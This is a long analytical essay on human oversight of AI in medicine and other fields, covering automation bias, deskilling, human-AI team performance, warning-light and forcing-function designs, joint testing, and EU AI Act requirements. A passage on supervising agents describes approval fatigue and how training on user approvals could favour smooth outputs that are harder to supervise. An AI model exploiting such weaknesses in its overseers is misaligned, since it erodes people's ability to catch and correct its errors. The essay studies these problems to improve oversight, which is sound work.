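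They also objected that the experiment measured situation awareness by asking crews which readings had been important. The lumberjack effect concerns whether people know the current readings, and an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The crews reported more trouble staying involved as automation increased. The experiment also didn't measure routine performance, so there was nothing to compare with performance during failures.

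The last objection, that eight crews may have been too few to show a difference, is weaker. A small sample could hide a decline in performance, but it doesn't easily explain why awareness rose. A later analysis with more data from the same series of experiments also found no decline.

The objection about the valve seems right to me, because a person can correct an AI only if she notices that it has gone wrong. The nuclear experiment provides almost no evidence on whether people notice this, and the 18 studies remain the better evidence. But they don't show how large the effect is among professionals at work, which Wickens and colleagues call an open issue.

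It is even less clear when a person can correct a language model. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, divide automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do and specifying the action. Generative AI does all four at once, for people with no training and on any subject. Pak and colleagues argue that the classic effects of automation were found in trained operators doing limited tasks, so nobody knows whether the effects will be weaker, stronger or different for chatbots.

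### Loss of skill

A doctor who rejects wrong advice still needs the skill to find the right answer, and Bainbridge expected such skill to fade without practice. If the doctor in the table could solve only 30% of the cases in which she rejected wrong advice, instead of 60%, she could reject only about 1.2% of the right advice from a 95% accurate AI before she became less accurate than the AI alone.

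The best-known evidence that AI has this effect is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of four Polish centres that introduced an AI to mark possible growths on the screen. In the three months after the introduction, the share of patients in whom doctors working without the AI found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The centres switched the AI on or off according to the date, so doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. Budzyń and colleagues left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction, when doctors were still getting used to the system.

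The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience. The two rates come from 795 patients before and 648 after, and the drop of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding a growth were still 31% lower.

The adjustment matters because the later patients were slightly younger, which makes growths less likely, and more often male, which makes them more likely. But it cannot account for everything that changed. The records gave no reason for the examination in more than a third of cases. The doctors may also have been busier, and could have missed more growths if they spent less time on each patient. The study counted 795 colonoscopies before the AI arrived and 1,382 afterwards, with and without AI. Sánchez adds seasonal variation and a general trend over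 time as possible causes. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, likewise warned against concluding that the AI alone was responsible, in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

Even if the AI did cause the drop, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. The doctors may have got used to waiting for the marker and searched less actively on the days without it. It would be surprising if doctors with nearly 28 years' experience lost much skill in three months, during which they still did about half of their colonoscopies without AI. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and that he suspected over-reliance was part of the explanation. Such a habit might fade in less time than it takes to relearn a lost skill.

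The drop may also matter less to patients than it seems. Doctors found almost the same number of advanced growths, the more dangerous kind, in both periods (0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy). But these growths are rare, so the study could easily have missed a difference.

A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). They counted the patients in whom a doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

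| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI significantly helped only the inexperienced doctors. Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last, in an analysis that allowed for differences between individual doctors.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. For experienced doctors, the Norwegian results are compatible with a fall in detection rate from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. AI did not raise these doctors' detection rate while they had it, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose skill. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Together the studies leave it uncertain whether a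 few months with AI makes doctors worse when they work without it. Neither study can show what happens to people who train with AI from the start and never acquire the skill, which was Bainbridge's greater worry.

An organisation might also let skill decline deliberately. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of an organisation that uses an automated checker and human experts to find errors. When the checker is better, the organisation finds fewer extra errors by training its experts, so it spends less on training them, even though it foresees that the checker will sometimes fail.

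In their numerical example, an organisation with the best checker finds 99.3% of errors while the checker works, and one with the weakest finds 86.8%. When the checker fails, the first organisation finds only 21.5% and the second 75.0%. This gap shrinks to six percentage points within ten periods as the first organisation retrains its staff.

These figures are assumptions, but they show why a good record in normal operation is a poor guide to what happens in a breakdown. The better checker could still have been the right choice. At these detection rates, the first organisation would find more errors overall as long as its checker was out of action less than about 19% of the time. The weaker checker is preferable only if failures are frequent or if errors during a failure do much more harm than usual.

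### Supervising AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps and may ask a person to approve some of them. To fix a company's software, for example, it might find the fault, change the code and test it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising agents weakens the abilities people need to supervise them.

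They argue first that an agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them, while the user is also trying to do her own work. She approves one request after another and gradually stops reading them, which the industry calls approval fatigue. She also takes shortcuts to save time. Interviews with experienced developers found that some assumed an agent would do what its plan described, or that code was correct if it passed its tests. The agent also does the work that used to keep her in practice, so she becomes less able to recognise a bad step even when she does look.

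Mitchell and colleagues add a danger that Bainbridge's plants did not have. Developers often train AI systems on users' reactions. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, and developers treat approval as a sign of success, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The next version would then be harder to supervise, although nobody intended this.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as it goes. They also argue that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. The first difference makes the task harder, but people might still get better at it. The second argument is more convincing, because an update can invalidate what a user has learned. Mitchell and colleagues partly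 accept another objection, that better tools would help, but they doubt that any display can make up for exhaustion after a long session.

Their case is stronger on fatigue than on lasting loss of ability. Much of the evidence they cite about AI comes from developers' own accounts and short studies, including one that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Such evidence can't show whether someone who has supervised agents for a year catches fewer of their errors than she did at the start. The distinction matters because a night's sleep may relieve a reviewer's fatigue but won't restore her forgotten knowledge of how the software works.

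### What people and AI achieve together

Experiments that measure people alone, AI alone and the two together offer a more direct test. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. Researchers usually consider a value of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

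| Comparison | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI helped people, but on average an organisation would have done better to use only the person or only the AI, whichever was more accurate. Showing people the AI's explanation or confidence made no significant difference.

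Two tasks from one earlier study illustrate the pattern. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. For every 100 reviews, people changed four more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors in every 100 answers.

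Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. Malone says in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that a person who is better than the AI is probably also better at deciding which of them to trust. This is likely, but they did not test it, and the break-even condition explains part of the pattern more simply. Suppose someone corrects 45% of an AI's errors and rejects 5% of its right answers. With an 80% accurate AI, she corrects nine cases in 100 and spoils four. With a 95% accurate AI, she corrects 2.25 and spoils 4.75, so her changes make the results worse overall even though she is no worse at judging advice.

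The average loss may be slightly exaggerated. When a person and an AI are about equally good, either may score higher in a given experiment by chance, so comparing their joint score with the higher individual score sets the standard a little too high. The experiments also vary greatly, and about 85% of the results come from tasks with a fixed set of options. When the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, a person and an AI together did slightly better than either alone, though the gain could be due to chance.

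Most of these experiments are older than the language models that doctors now use. An early trial with GPT-4 became well known because the AI did much better alone. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. All could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the reasons for and against them and the proposed next steps.

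The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone had a median of 92%. The physicians did not necessarily see advice as good as that, because the researchers had refined the instructions they gave GPT-4, while the physicians wrote their own, and 29 of the 50 used such systems less than once a month or had hardly tried them. GPT-4's score also comes from only three runs through six cases, and its estimated advantage of 16 percentage points over the physicians without AI has a confidence interval from 2 to 30. To apply the break-even condition, researchers need to know the accuracy of the advice that people actually received.

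Later trials found larger benefits for physicians, but still no clear advantage over the AI alone. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) review several of these trials in *AI Consilium*. In a 2025 trial by Goh's group on managing patients, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and they did not reliably beat GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 randomised trial, Everett and colleagues had an AI give its opinion either before or after the physician gave theirs. Physicians did better with either arrangement than with conventional resources, but neither arrangement proved better than the AI alone.

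When an AI gives a second opinion, the physician has already made her own judgement independently, which may help avoid anchoring. She must still settle any disagreement between the two, and if she keeps her own answer too often, she rejects correct advice that she would have accepted had she seen it first.

Bokov and colleagues also cite two 2026 meta-analyses, which found that clinicians using language models do better on average than clinicians alone on several measures of diagnosis. The benefit varies by model and type of case, and many of the underlying studies have a substantial risk of bias.

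*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a newer trial of advice given during a conversation with a patient. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some consultations, chosen at random, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses. The doctors could list up to three diagnoses, and the right one was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. Their first choice was right in 57% and 47.8% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. The doctors without the assistant could not look anything up, which probably made it seem more useful than it would be in a clinic. The company that makes the assistant was involved in the study.

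Cusacovich and colleagues also ran the assistant unseen in the consultations where doctors had no help, so they could check how often doctors made its mistakes without seeing its advice. When its leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis first in 55.8% of cases, compared with 38.8% for doctors who did not see it. The 17-point difference is consistent with anchoring, though it could be due to chance. On these deliberately hard cases, doctors would have shared more than a third of the AI's errors even without seeing its advice.

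### When people and AI make different mistakes

If people and AI often make different mistakes, each could correct the other, even when one is more accurate. *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes a test of this idea on more than 2,100 written cases with known diagnoses. The researchers combined over 40,000 diagnoses by medical professionals and five language models into simulated groups.

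On average, groups of models did better than 85% of the human diagnosticians. But when the models failed, a human often knew the answer. Adding one model to a group of people, or one person to a group of models, improved the result, and mixed groups with several of each did best. The gains were larger for open questions with many possible answers than for yes-or-no decisions.

Suppose an AI is right in 90% of cases, two doctors are each right in 80%, and all three err independently. A hospital follows the AI unless both doctors give the same different answer. When the AI is wrong, both doctors are right 64% of the time and outvote it. When the AI is right, both doctors are wrong only 4% of the time. If there are many possible diagnoses, they may give the same wrong one in only a fifth of those cases, so they outvote a correct AI 0.8% of the time. The group is then right in about 95.7% of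 cases.

On a yes-or-no question, two doctors who are both wrong always agree, so when the AI is right, they outvote it 4% of the time, and the group's accuracy falls to 92.8%. The benefit also shrinks if the doctors tend to get the same cases wrong as the AI. If each doctor were right in only 40% of the cases the AI gets wrong, the group would answer about 90.9% of open questions correctly, barely better than the AI.

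The pooled groups avoid two of the problems that a doctor using an AI faces. In the example, the doctors answer without seeing the AI's advice, so it cannot influence them. A fixed rule also settles disagreements, so nobody has to judge in each case whether the AI's argument is convincing. The result is therefore good evidence that people have knowledge that the models lack, but weaker evidence that a doctor reading an AI's advice will use what she knows.

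The break-even condition applies to pooling too. If the AI in the example were right in 99% of cases, the group would be right in about 98.8% of open questions and 95.7% of yes-or-no questions, so including the two doctors would make the results worse. A better rule would give their votes less weight as the AI improved, until they hardly counted. The Max Planck study used models from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3, and newer ones probably make fewer errors for people to correct. The institute also points out that the cases were written descriptions, and that a right diagnosis does not guarantee the right treatment.

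### Reasons other than accuracy

The break-even condition weights every error equally, but a missed blood clot is worse than an unnecessary scan. Suppose each error the doctor corrects would have done four times as much harm as each one she introduces. With the 95% accurate AI, she could then reject up to about 9.5% of the correct advice, instead of 2.4%, and still do more good than harm. A person who is less accurate than the AI can therefore be useful if she is good at spotting its most dangerous errors. But if she mostly corrects trivial mistakes and sometimes wrongly overrules the AI about a clot, she can do more harm than good even when she corrects more errors than she introduces.

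The condition also assumes that each case has one right answer. Two patients with the same pneumonia may reasonably make different choices, one going to hospital because she lives alone and the other being treated at home because he dreads hospitals. An AI can lay out the risks, but the patient and doctor are not making an error if they decide against its recommendation.

An AI can also be accurate at predicting the wrong thing. The algorithm that used past spending to measure illness may have predicted spending very well. If so, someone who checked each prediction against later bills would have found little to correct. They could have found the fault by asking what the hospital was using the predictions for. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly argue that how well people perform with an AI's help matters even when the AI scores higher alone, because the AI may not match human values and because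 legal, ethical and safety concerns can rule out full automation.

In the European Union, the law is already one of these reasons. As Gan and Gan describe the AI Act, Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not specify how these people are to stay competent once the AI does the routine work. A hospital could therefore appoint a well-qualified doctor to oversee its AI and not know, five years later, how many of the AI's errors she would catch.

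## Designing and testing the person and the AI together

A hospital can find out how many AI errors its overseeing doctor would catch by giving her cases in which the AI is wrong and counting how many she notices. Such tests are central to human-centred design, which here means judging a design by the decisions people make with the system. By this standard, a diagnostic assistant fails if doctors who use it treat their patients no better than before, even if it is accurate and popular.

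### Endsley's proposals

In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley follows her five ironies with proposals for dealing with them. She describes several as only partial solutions.

| Proposal | Problem it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI output and name its sources | Fluent language hides how trustworthy an answer is | Sources give people something to check, but the label alone seems to do little |
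| Explain recommendations and show what the system is doing | People can't form an accurate mental model | Mixed for explanations, better for live displays |
| State limits and biases | People can't tell when to use the system | Small, inconsistent effects for general warnings |
| Give people meaningful control | People compensate badly for a capable system's faults | Mostly indirect |
| Train people and keep their skills in use | Skills fade without practice, as Bainbridge warned | Some support for practice, weak support for lessons about AI |
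| Test people and AI together before each release | Nobody can predict joint performance from the AI's accuracy alone | Many experiments in which the two together did worse than the AI |
| Make the AI more capable | AI is still not that intelligent | Rapid progress since 2023 |

Endsley wants AI to be labelled so that people will adjust their expectations, and she discourages the words "intelligent" and "autonomous" because they lead people to expect too much. But a label protects people only if they are more careful with an AI's advice than with a person's, and two experiments suggest that they aren't. The AI label didn't protect physicians from wrong advice, and Glickman and Sharot's participants picked up more bias when they saw the label.

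In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI), Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested statements about an AI's limits on 418 people in the UK. Each person rated 15 predictions by an AI that estimates whether a skin mark is cancerous. Before starting, some people saw no example predictions, and others saw confident ones, unconfident ones or both. One group saw both and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction.

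People who received this warning rated individual predictions differently from people who had seen no examples, but the difference was small and did not appear on every measure. The examples alone made no reliable difference. People's ratings didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases. The set of cases a person saw explained about 31% of the variation in how closely trust matched the AI's performance, compared with about 3% for the information given beforehand.

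Ventura and colleagues conclude that experience with the system matters more than advance information, but part of the difference may be arithmetic. Someone who gives every prediction a trust rating of 70% is 10 points off if the AI got 80% of her cases right and 20 points off if it got 50% right, even if she noticed nothing about its performance. The set of cases explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

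The warning was also hard to use because it didn't specify which predictions to doubt. A doctor who knows that a classifier often fails on patients with a metal implant near the lung can read those X-rays herself. Endsley asks developers to find and document such limits. They may miss some, so she also wants AI systems to detect cases they can't handle and request help.

Endsley uses "meaningful control" to mean that people can keep track of what the AI is doing and correct it in time. An override button is not enough if nobody has time to decide when to press it. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective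 and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of answers the AI tended to mark too generously, or to settle borderline cases. The workshops recorded how participants experienced the work, so they don't show which approach catches the most errors.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose dividing oversight among several people. For example, a radiologist corrects individual reports, a developer looks at results from many patients, and a compliance officer can demand that the company retrain the system. This division may help reveal hidden bias, because a doctor who sees one missed pneumonia in a child can't tell whether it is part of a pattern. Gaube and colleagues also warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so.

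Endsley recommends training in which people practise the task without AI, learn how the AI behaves and take refresher courses when it changes. Kessel and Wickens's experiment on manual control supports practising without AI. There is less support for lessons about AI, because the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' 2025 trial had taken such lessons and wrong advice still influenced them.

### A warning light for doubtful advice

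Reminding people as they make a decision may work better than teaching them beforehand. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, cite medical studies in which prompts such as checklists improved diagnosis more than lessons about bias did.

Qazi and colleagues tested such a prompt in their second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians, all trained in using language models, each assessed six written cases. They could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 for each case, but the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six. One group received only the recommendations. The other group also received a notice of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a red, orange or green traffic-light rating of each recommendation. Reviewers who didn't know which group an answer came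 from scored the physicians' reasoning. The group that received the notice and ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is better evidence than the 2025 trial's, because both groups received equally flawed advice. But the gain is an average over all six cases. If it came entirely from the three with planted errors, it was about 15 points in those cases. It could also have come partly from physicians following good advice more readily when the light was favourable. This trial also can't separate the effect of the notice from that of the light, or show whether either group did better than physicians would have without ChatGPT.

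According to the trial's registry entry, written before the trial began, the light's color depends on the average confidence of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. One of these models also gave the advice. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests, green if the average is 100%, and orange in between.

Averaging the models' confidence can hide disagreement between them. Suppose ChatGPT's test accuracy is 85%. If two models are 100% confident in a recommendation and the third is only 60% confident, the average is about 87% and the light is orange. The light would also be orange if all three were 87% confident, but a doctor would probably want to know when one model is much less confident than the others.

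The planted errors may also have made the light look more useful than it would be in practice. Qazi and colleagues put the errors into the recommendations, so GPT-5.1 was rating mistakes it might never have made. It would probably detect its own mistakes less often, because whatever led it to the wrong diagnosis could also lead it to rate that diagnosis highly.

A more basic worry is that physicians may rely on the light instead of checking the advice themselves. Suppose a doctor without a light catches five of every ten errors in the advice. With one, she catches 80% of the errors it flags but only 10% of the others, because she hardly reads advice that comes with a green light. If the light flags eight of the ten errors, she catches 6.6 on average, which is an improvement. If it flags four, she catches 3.8, fewer than she would without it. With these numbers, the light helps only if it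 flags more than about 57% of the errors.

These figures are invented, but earlier experiments suggest that people can become less watchful when no warning appears. The breast-screening readers found fewer cancers when the AI failed to mark them than when they worked without AI. So doctors may well shift some of their trust from the advice to the light. That is no reason to reject the light if it detects errors better than the doctor does, but the errors it misses become harder to catch.

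Those will often be errors the models share. If each of three models overlooked 20% of wrong recommendations, independently of the others, all three would overlook only 0.8% of them. But if 15% of the errors came from an outdated guideline that all three learned from, at least 15% would get past the light, and adding a fourth model trained on the same guideline wouldn't catch them. A test of the light should therefore include wrong recommendations that all the models rate highly. A hospital could also add a check that doesn't depend on a language model, such as a program that compares each prescription with the patient's recorded allergies.

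### Committing to an answer before seeing advice

Another approach is to hide the advice until the doctor has recorded her own opinion. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) calls this "delayed prediction" and describes a system for eye specialists that shows the AI's findings only after they have submitted their own. The doctor then can't anchor on the advice when she first examines the patient, and any disagreement is visible.

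Buçinca and colleagues ran an influential early experiment on such designs with 199 people recruited online. For each pictured meal, participants replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them. Some people saw its suggestions immediately. Others had to wait 30 seconds, click a button to see them, or make their own choice first and then decide whether to change it. Buçinca and colleagues call the last three designs cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt quick, habitual decisions.

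The forcing designs significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and explanation immediately, but people still followed some wrong suggestions on meals where they would have chosen better alone. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. Only one of the three designs required people to answer before seeing the suggestion, so the combined result is weaker evidence for that requirement than later papers sometimes imply.

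Newer results are mixed. In Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a researcher named Xu reports that people, even physicians, deferred more to an AI's recommendation when they saw it first. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients would become violent, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work suggesting that such designs can even worsen automation bias. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, AI advice helped physicians whichever opinion came first.

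The results may be mixed partly because committing to an answer protects only the first judgement. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists judged mammograms and then reassessed them with an AI's output. Some changed their rating because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. A doctor who has wrongly diagnosed pneumonia may therefore become more confident in the diagnosis when the AI agrees, without looking at the X-ray again.

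Committing to a judgment before seeing the AI's advice takes time. Suppose a doctor needs three minutes to read an X-ray herself and one minute to review an AI's reading. For 30 X-rays, reading them herself takes 90 minutes and reviewing the AI's readings takes 30. If she has to record her own reading first every time, she spends at least 90 minutes, so the AI may improve her accuracy but no longer saves her time. A hospital that bought the system to shorten its queue will be tempted to drop the requirement.

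The hospital could instead hide the AI's reading for six of the 30 X-rays, chosen at random, which would bring the total to about 42 minutes. Reading those six unaided would keep her in practice, which is why Bainbridge wanted operators to run the plant by hand for part of each shift. The hospital would also slowly learn how often she is right when the AI is wrong. If the AI errs in 5% of cases, the hidden readings would include only about six errors in 20 working days. She could still anchor on the AI's reading for the other 24 X-rays each day.

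People may also resist such designs. Participants in the meal experiment gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can increase mental effort and worsen performance.

Some physicians also object to other ways of making advice less directive. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), an AI recommended a treatment to some participants, gave others several options to consider, and told others which options to avoid. Of the 158 who left comments, 23 said they would rather see what to do than what not to do, and some who got several options found them confusing. Seven wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient, and five of those had received an ordinary recommendation.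 Comments can't show which format led to the best decisions, but doctors will stop using a design they dislike unless someone requires them to use it.

### A joint test for one diagnostic assistant

A hospital can't learn from any of these experiments how well its own doctors will do with its own system. Suppose it wants to introduce a language model that reads each breathless patient's notes, test results and X-ray and suggests a diagnosis. Endsley would have the hospital test the doctors and the model together, in realistic conditions, before using the model on patients.

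The hospital first runs the model on 200 consecutive past patients whose diagnoses were later confirmed. The model misdiagnoses 12 of them, an error rate of 6%. The hospital uses consecutive patients because a selection of interesting cases would give a misleading rate.

It then chooses 100 cases for the doctors. The model got 80 of them right and 12 wrong. In the other eight, the researchers edit the model's advice to leave out a blood clot in the lung, a dangerous error that is too rare for the hospital to have found enough real examples. The model's own errors tend to occur on hard cases, where doctors struggle too, but these planted errors can occur on easy ones. A test that used only planted errors would probably make doctors look better at correcting the model than they are, so the hospital reports the two kinds separately.

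Forty doctors take part, chosen to include juniors and night staff as well as enthusiasts. Each diagnoses 50 cases with the model and the other 50 without it. The researchers swap the two sets for half of the doctors, so every case is diagnosed both with and without advice, but no doctor sees a case twice. Comparing the diagnoses made with and without advice shows how it changes decisions. Chanda and colleagues had to make participants answer before seeing the advice, which this design avoids.

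With ten wrong recommendations for each doctor, the test yields 400 decisions about wrong advice, enough to estimate the share that doctors correct to within about five percentage points. If only 6% of the advice were wrong, there would be 120 such decisions and the margin would be about nine points. (Both margins are really somewhat wider, because the same doctors and cases appear repeatedly.)

Suppose the results are as follows, and are similar for natural and planted errors.

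| | Advice right | Advice wrong | In the test (20% wrong) | In ordinary use (6% wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 82% | 60% | 77.6% | 80.7% |
| Model alone | 100% | 0% | 80.0% | 94.0% |
| Doctors with the model | 96% | 40% | 84.8% | 92.6% |

In the test, doctors with the model do better than either alone. But the test contains over three times as many model errors as ordinary practice, and after the hospital adjusts for this, the model alone does slightly better. For every 100 patients, the doctors correct 2.4 of the model's errors and change about 3.8 of its right answers to wrong ones. They still do more good than harm if each error they correct is at least 1.6 times as serious as each one they introduce, so the hospital needs to check which errors these are. If the doctors are mostly catching blood clots that the model missed, the hospital should keep them in charge.

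The adjustment assumes that doctors catch the same share of errors when errors are rare. They may catch a smaller share in practice, because people in a test expect to find something wrong. The hospital could run part of the test late in a shift, with interruptions, or spread it over several weeks with fewer errors. It shouldn't plant errors in the care of real patients. That would be dangerous, and it could teach doctors to distrust the system, as Bainbridge warned about staged failures.

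Besides accuracy, the hospital should record how long each diagnosis takes and examine results separately for groups such as children and very old patients. Endsley would also measure the doctors' trust and situation awareness. For example, the researchers could ask a doctor afterwards how often she thinks the model was right, and whether she noticed that the patient's oxygen had fallen. A better display might help if doctors missed errors because they never looked at the oxygen reading, but probably not if they saw the reading and believed the model anyway.

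Such tests are becoming cheaper. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* proposes that hospitals use language models to write realistic cases for large, low-cost simulations. But its own cases described breast scans in words, so they couldn't show how AI advice changes a doctor's reading of an actual image. Written cases also leave out colleagues, relatives and the patient.

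Endsley wants people to test each new version before using it. Suppose an update raises a model's accuracy from 94% to 96%. It corrects five of the six errors the old version made in every 100 cases, but introduces three new ones. Three of the new version's four errors are then in cases where experience has taught doctors to trust the model. The hospital can find these cases in a day by running both versions on the same 200 patients. It should then test some of the cases on doctors who have used the old version for months, because newcomers have no outdated mental model to mislead them.

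Companies may update a language model more often than a hospital can assemble 40 doctors for a test. A reasonable compromise is to run every update on the stored cases and repeat the test with doctors only if the new errors exceed a limit set in advance or include a dangerous kind. The hospital would keep using the old version until this testing is finished, if its contract allows.

### What the law and professional bodies ask

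The European Union's AI Act will require some of this. Under Article 14, as published in 2024, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system.

Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but an amendment adopted that year postponed these rules for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's third annex, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate. A diagnostic assistant sold as a medical device would probably fall into the second group.

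One reason for the delay is that European standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the others are still being prepared. What counts as enough protection against automation bias is therefore unsettled.

People can be aware of a bias and still not resist it. Vicente and Matute's students estimated the AI's error rate fairly accurately and still copied its errors. An on-screen warning, which a company might use to try to satisfy Article 14, may therefore not be enough. Gaube and colleagues propose judging oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. An inspector can't measure this by confirming that a warning exists, but a test of the person and the AI together can measure it at least roughly.

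HFES's *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use* goes further than Article 14 on testing. It says companies should test safety-critical systems with representative users in realistic conditions, and show that people can notice failures and take over in time even when distracted or not very alert. It also calls for new training with every software update and would make developers liable for how their systems perform, since users often can't know a system's limits. Several passages closely match Endsley's paper, so the document is better seen as professional endorsement of her proposals than as independent evidence for them.

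HFES may be too strict in requiring safety to be at least as good with AI as without it, both when the system is reliable and when it is not. The diagnostic assistant would fail this requirement, because in cases where its advice was wrong, doctors were right 60% of the time on their own and only 40% with the model. Yet across all cases, they would correctly diagnose about 12 more patients in every 100 with the model. The requirement makes more sense for an aircraft, where a single failure can kill everyone on board, than for a system whose errors each affect one patient. Even so, a hospital could reasonably set a separate limit on how much worse doctors may become at catching the most dangerous errors.

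### Whether human variability is the problem

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, object to trying to make people more reliable. They argue that human factors researchers have compared people with machines since the 1940s, concluded that people are too variable, and used training, procedures, design and automation to control them. But designers can't foresee everything that happens at work, so a system functions only because people adapt. Attempts to remove this variability therefore backfire, as Bainbridge argued automation did.

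In one of Hollnagel and Dekker's examples, new monitoring equipment in operating theatres didn't show anaesthetic teams rapid changes in blood pressure in a usable form. The teams invented an elaborate set-up routine, repeated before each operation, to get the display they needed. Hollnagel and Dekker also cite evidence that breaking the rules can be safer than following them in unusual situations. They say designers imagine a worker who is obedient most of the time and creative when necessary, and then blame real workers for not being like that.

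The criticism applies to parts of the joint test. Its cases have one right answer and fixed information, so a doctor who would normally phone the patient's daughter and learn about a recent long flight cannot do so. Requiring every doctor to record a diagnosis before seeing the advice might also delay treatment for a patient who has stopped breathing.

But variability can also harm people. A doctor who misses a clot because the AI suggested pneumonia isn't adapting to the details of her work. Hollnagel and Dekker give examples of valuable adaptation but don't count the times it went wrong. They also accept that variability has to stay "within acceptable limits", and finding those limits requires measuring results.

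The objection also applies less to Endsley than to the engineers of the 1940s. She wants people involved because they can handle new situations that AI can't, and she asks for roles that keep their expertise in use. Hollnagel and Dekker's account of the Boeing 737 MAX even supports her proposals. The aircraft had software that could push its nose down, and pilots couldn't adapt to it because nobody had told them about it or trained them for it.

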